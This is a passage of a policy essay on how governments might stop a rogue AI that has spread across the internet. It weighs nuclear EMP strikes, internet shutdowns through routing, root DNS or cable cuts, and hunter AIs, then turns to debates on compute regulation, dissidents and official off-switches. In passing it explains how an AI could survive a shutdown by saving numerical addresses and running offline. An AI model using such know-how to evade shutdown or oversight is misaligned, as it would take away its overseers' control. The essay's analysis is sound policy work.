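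The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One detonation produces a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, spaced out in time. A windowless metal building cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

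A global internet shutdown is less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that it would work. He examined three ways of attempting it:

| Method | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The largest network companies stop announcing which addresses they can reach | Many of them are outside the United States |
| Domain names | The 12 operators of the root servers, which anchor the system for looking up names, shut them down | Other servers keep copies, and computers can still connect by numerical address |
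| Physical links | Crews disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | There are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables |

Nine of the root operators have their headquarters in US territory, which makes the second method the easiest to begin. After about a day, most lookups would fail, and people would lose websites, payments and many public services. Bitcoin's nodes, however, save one another's numerical addresses and need domain names mainly to join the network. This method would therefore harm the public much more than an established peer-to-peer network, or an AI that had also saved the addresses it needed.

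Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points would be more effective. It would slow the AI's spread and make it hard for distant copies to coordinate, but it would also disrupt hospitals, banks, power companies and the people trying to respond. Blockchains might split while the links were down, but their nodes would keep the record and could start again. A model already on a computer could keep running without the internet, though it would need a connection to affect things elsewhere.

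Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He considers this speculative and points out that people could lose control of these programs too. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and advance planning with other countries.

The study excludes, by design, local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so it does not prove that nobody could stop a rogue AI. Vermeer thinks such measures would probably be better whenever authorities can identify specific targets. This makes it important to find out where an AI is running and who started it. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and proper attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

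### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the effort to control AI rests on a mistake. He argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* that AI is a varied set of applications, rather than a single technology, and that they run on the world's existing computers and networks. A government can't control the applications without also controlling those computers and networks. Mueller (2024) writes in *Rethinking AI Governance* that this would require rules for chips, data, networks, cloud companies and software distribution. He expects these rules to restrict speech, competition and experimentation, and to require "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on the people who asked for them. No single state has authority over the whole system.

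The usual reply is that the most capable models depend on a small and unusual part of that system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) helped establish the case for regulating computing power, which is that large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide and that governments can measure them and restrict access to them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who say that only around a dozen companies own data centres capable of training frontier models, even if they spread the work across several sites. Governments could monitor those companies without monitoring everyone's laptop. But the article adds that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs less communication and may be harder to monitor. Epoch AI's estimates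 of how far volunteer networks lag behind the frontier also support the reply.

This answers Mueller on training, but his objection is much stronger for models that are already public. Hu and Rong give the example of a compressed model with 27 billion weights running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. To be sure nobody was running a particular model of that size, a government would have to inspect private computers, and Mueller is right that this would amount to controlling computing in general. The rules he fears become necessary only if governments wait until a dangerous model is small, public and widely copied. An early decision about releasing its weights would interfere with far fewer people.

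Some supporters of regulating computing power share part of his concern. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn that such regulation could create new risks to society.

### Dissidents and the holder of the switch

Resistance to shutdown is valuable to people whose governments want to silence them. Tor, for example, helps people reach information that their governments block. A dissident might also want an AI model to translate banned books or answer questions that a local company's model refuses. If every host had to verify its customers' identities, and every payment had to pass through an exchange that did the same, secret police could use the records to find these users.

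Some controls threaten these people more than others. A licence for a cluster of 100,000 chips doesn't affect somebody running a small model at home, and neither does a rule that delays the release of one unusually dangerous model. Identity checks on every rented machine, and freezes without a court order, would affect dissidents directly. A government could limit the checks to large customers, though it would then miss small agents, and it could require a judge's approval for freezes lasting more than a few days. Neither limit would help people who are threatened by their own government.

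The other danger is concentrated power. The Cato Institute, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, complains that the executive branch can withdraw an American company's model with little justification and no published rules. It quotes no court that has limited this power, and it reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, expects the government to impose export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Future officials could use the same power against a model whose politics they disliked. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but even its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to officials choosing the company's customers.

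Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the June letter that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. But he wanted outside assessors to establish the risk, and he wanted protection against political favouritism. Hu and Rong go further and favour building limits into the technology itself, provided the people subject to them can understand and challenge the limits.

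Amodei's conditions are a reasonable answer to the Cato Institute, provided the assessors are independent and a court can quickly overrule the officials. They would not satisfy someone who also distrusts the courts. Decentralisation protects that person against a captured government, but it gives the same protection to the operator of a dangerous system. At least where elections and courts still work, replacing an official who abuses an off switch is easier than adding a switch to a system built without one.
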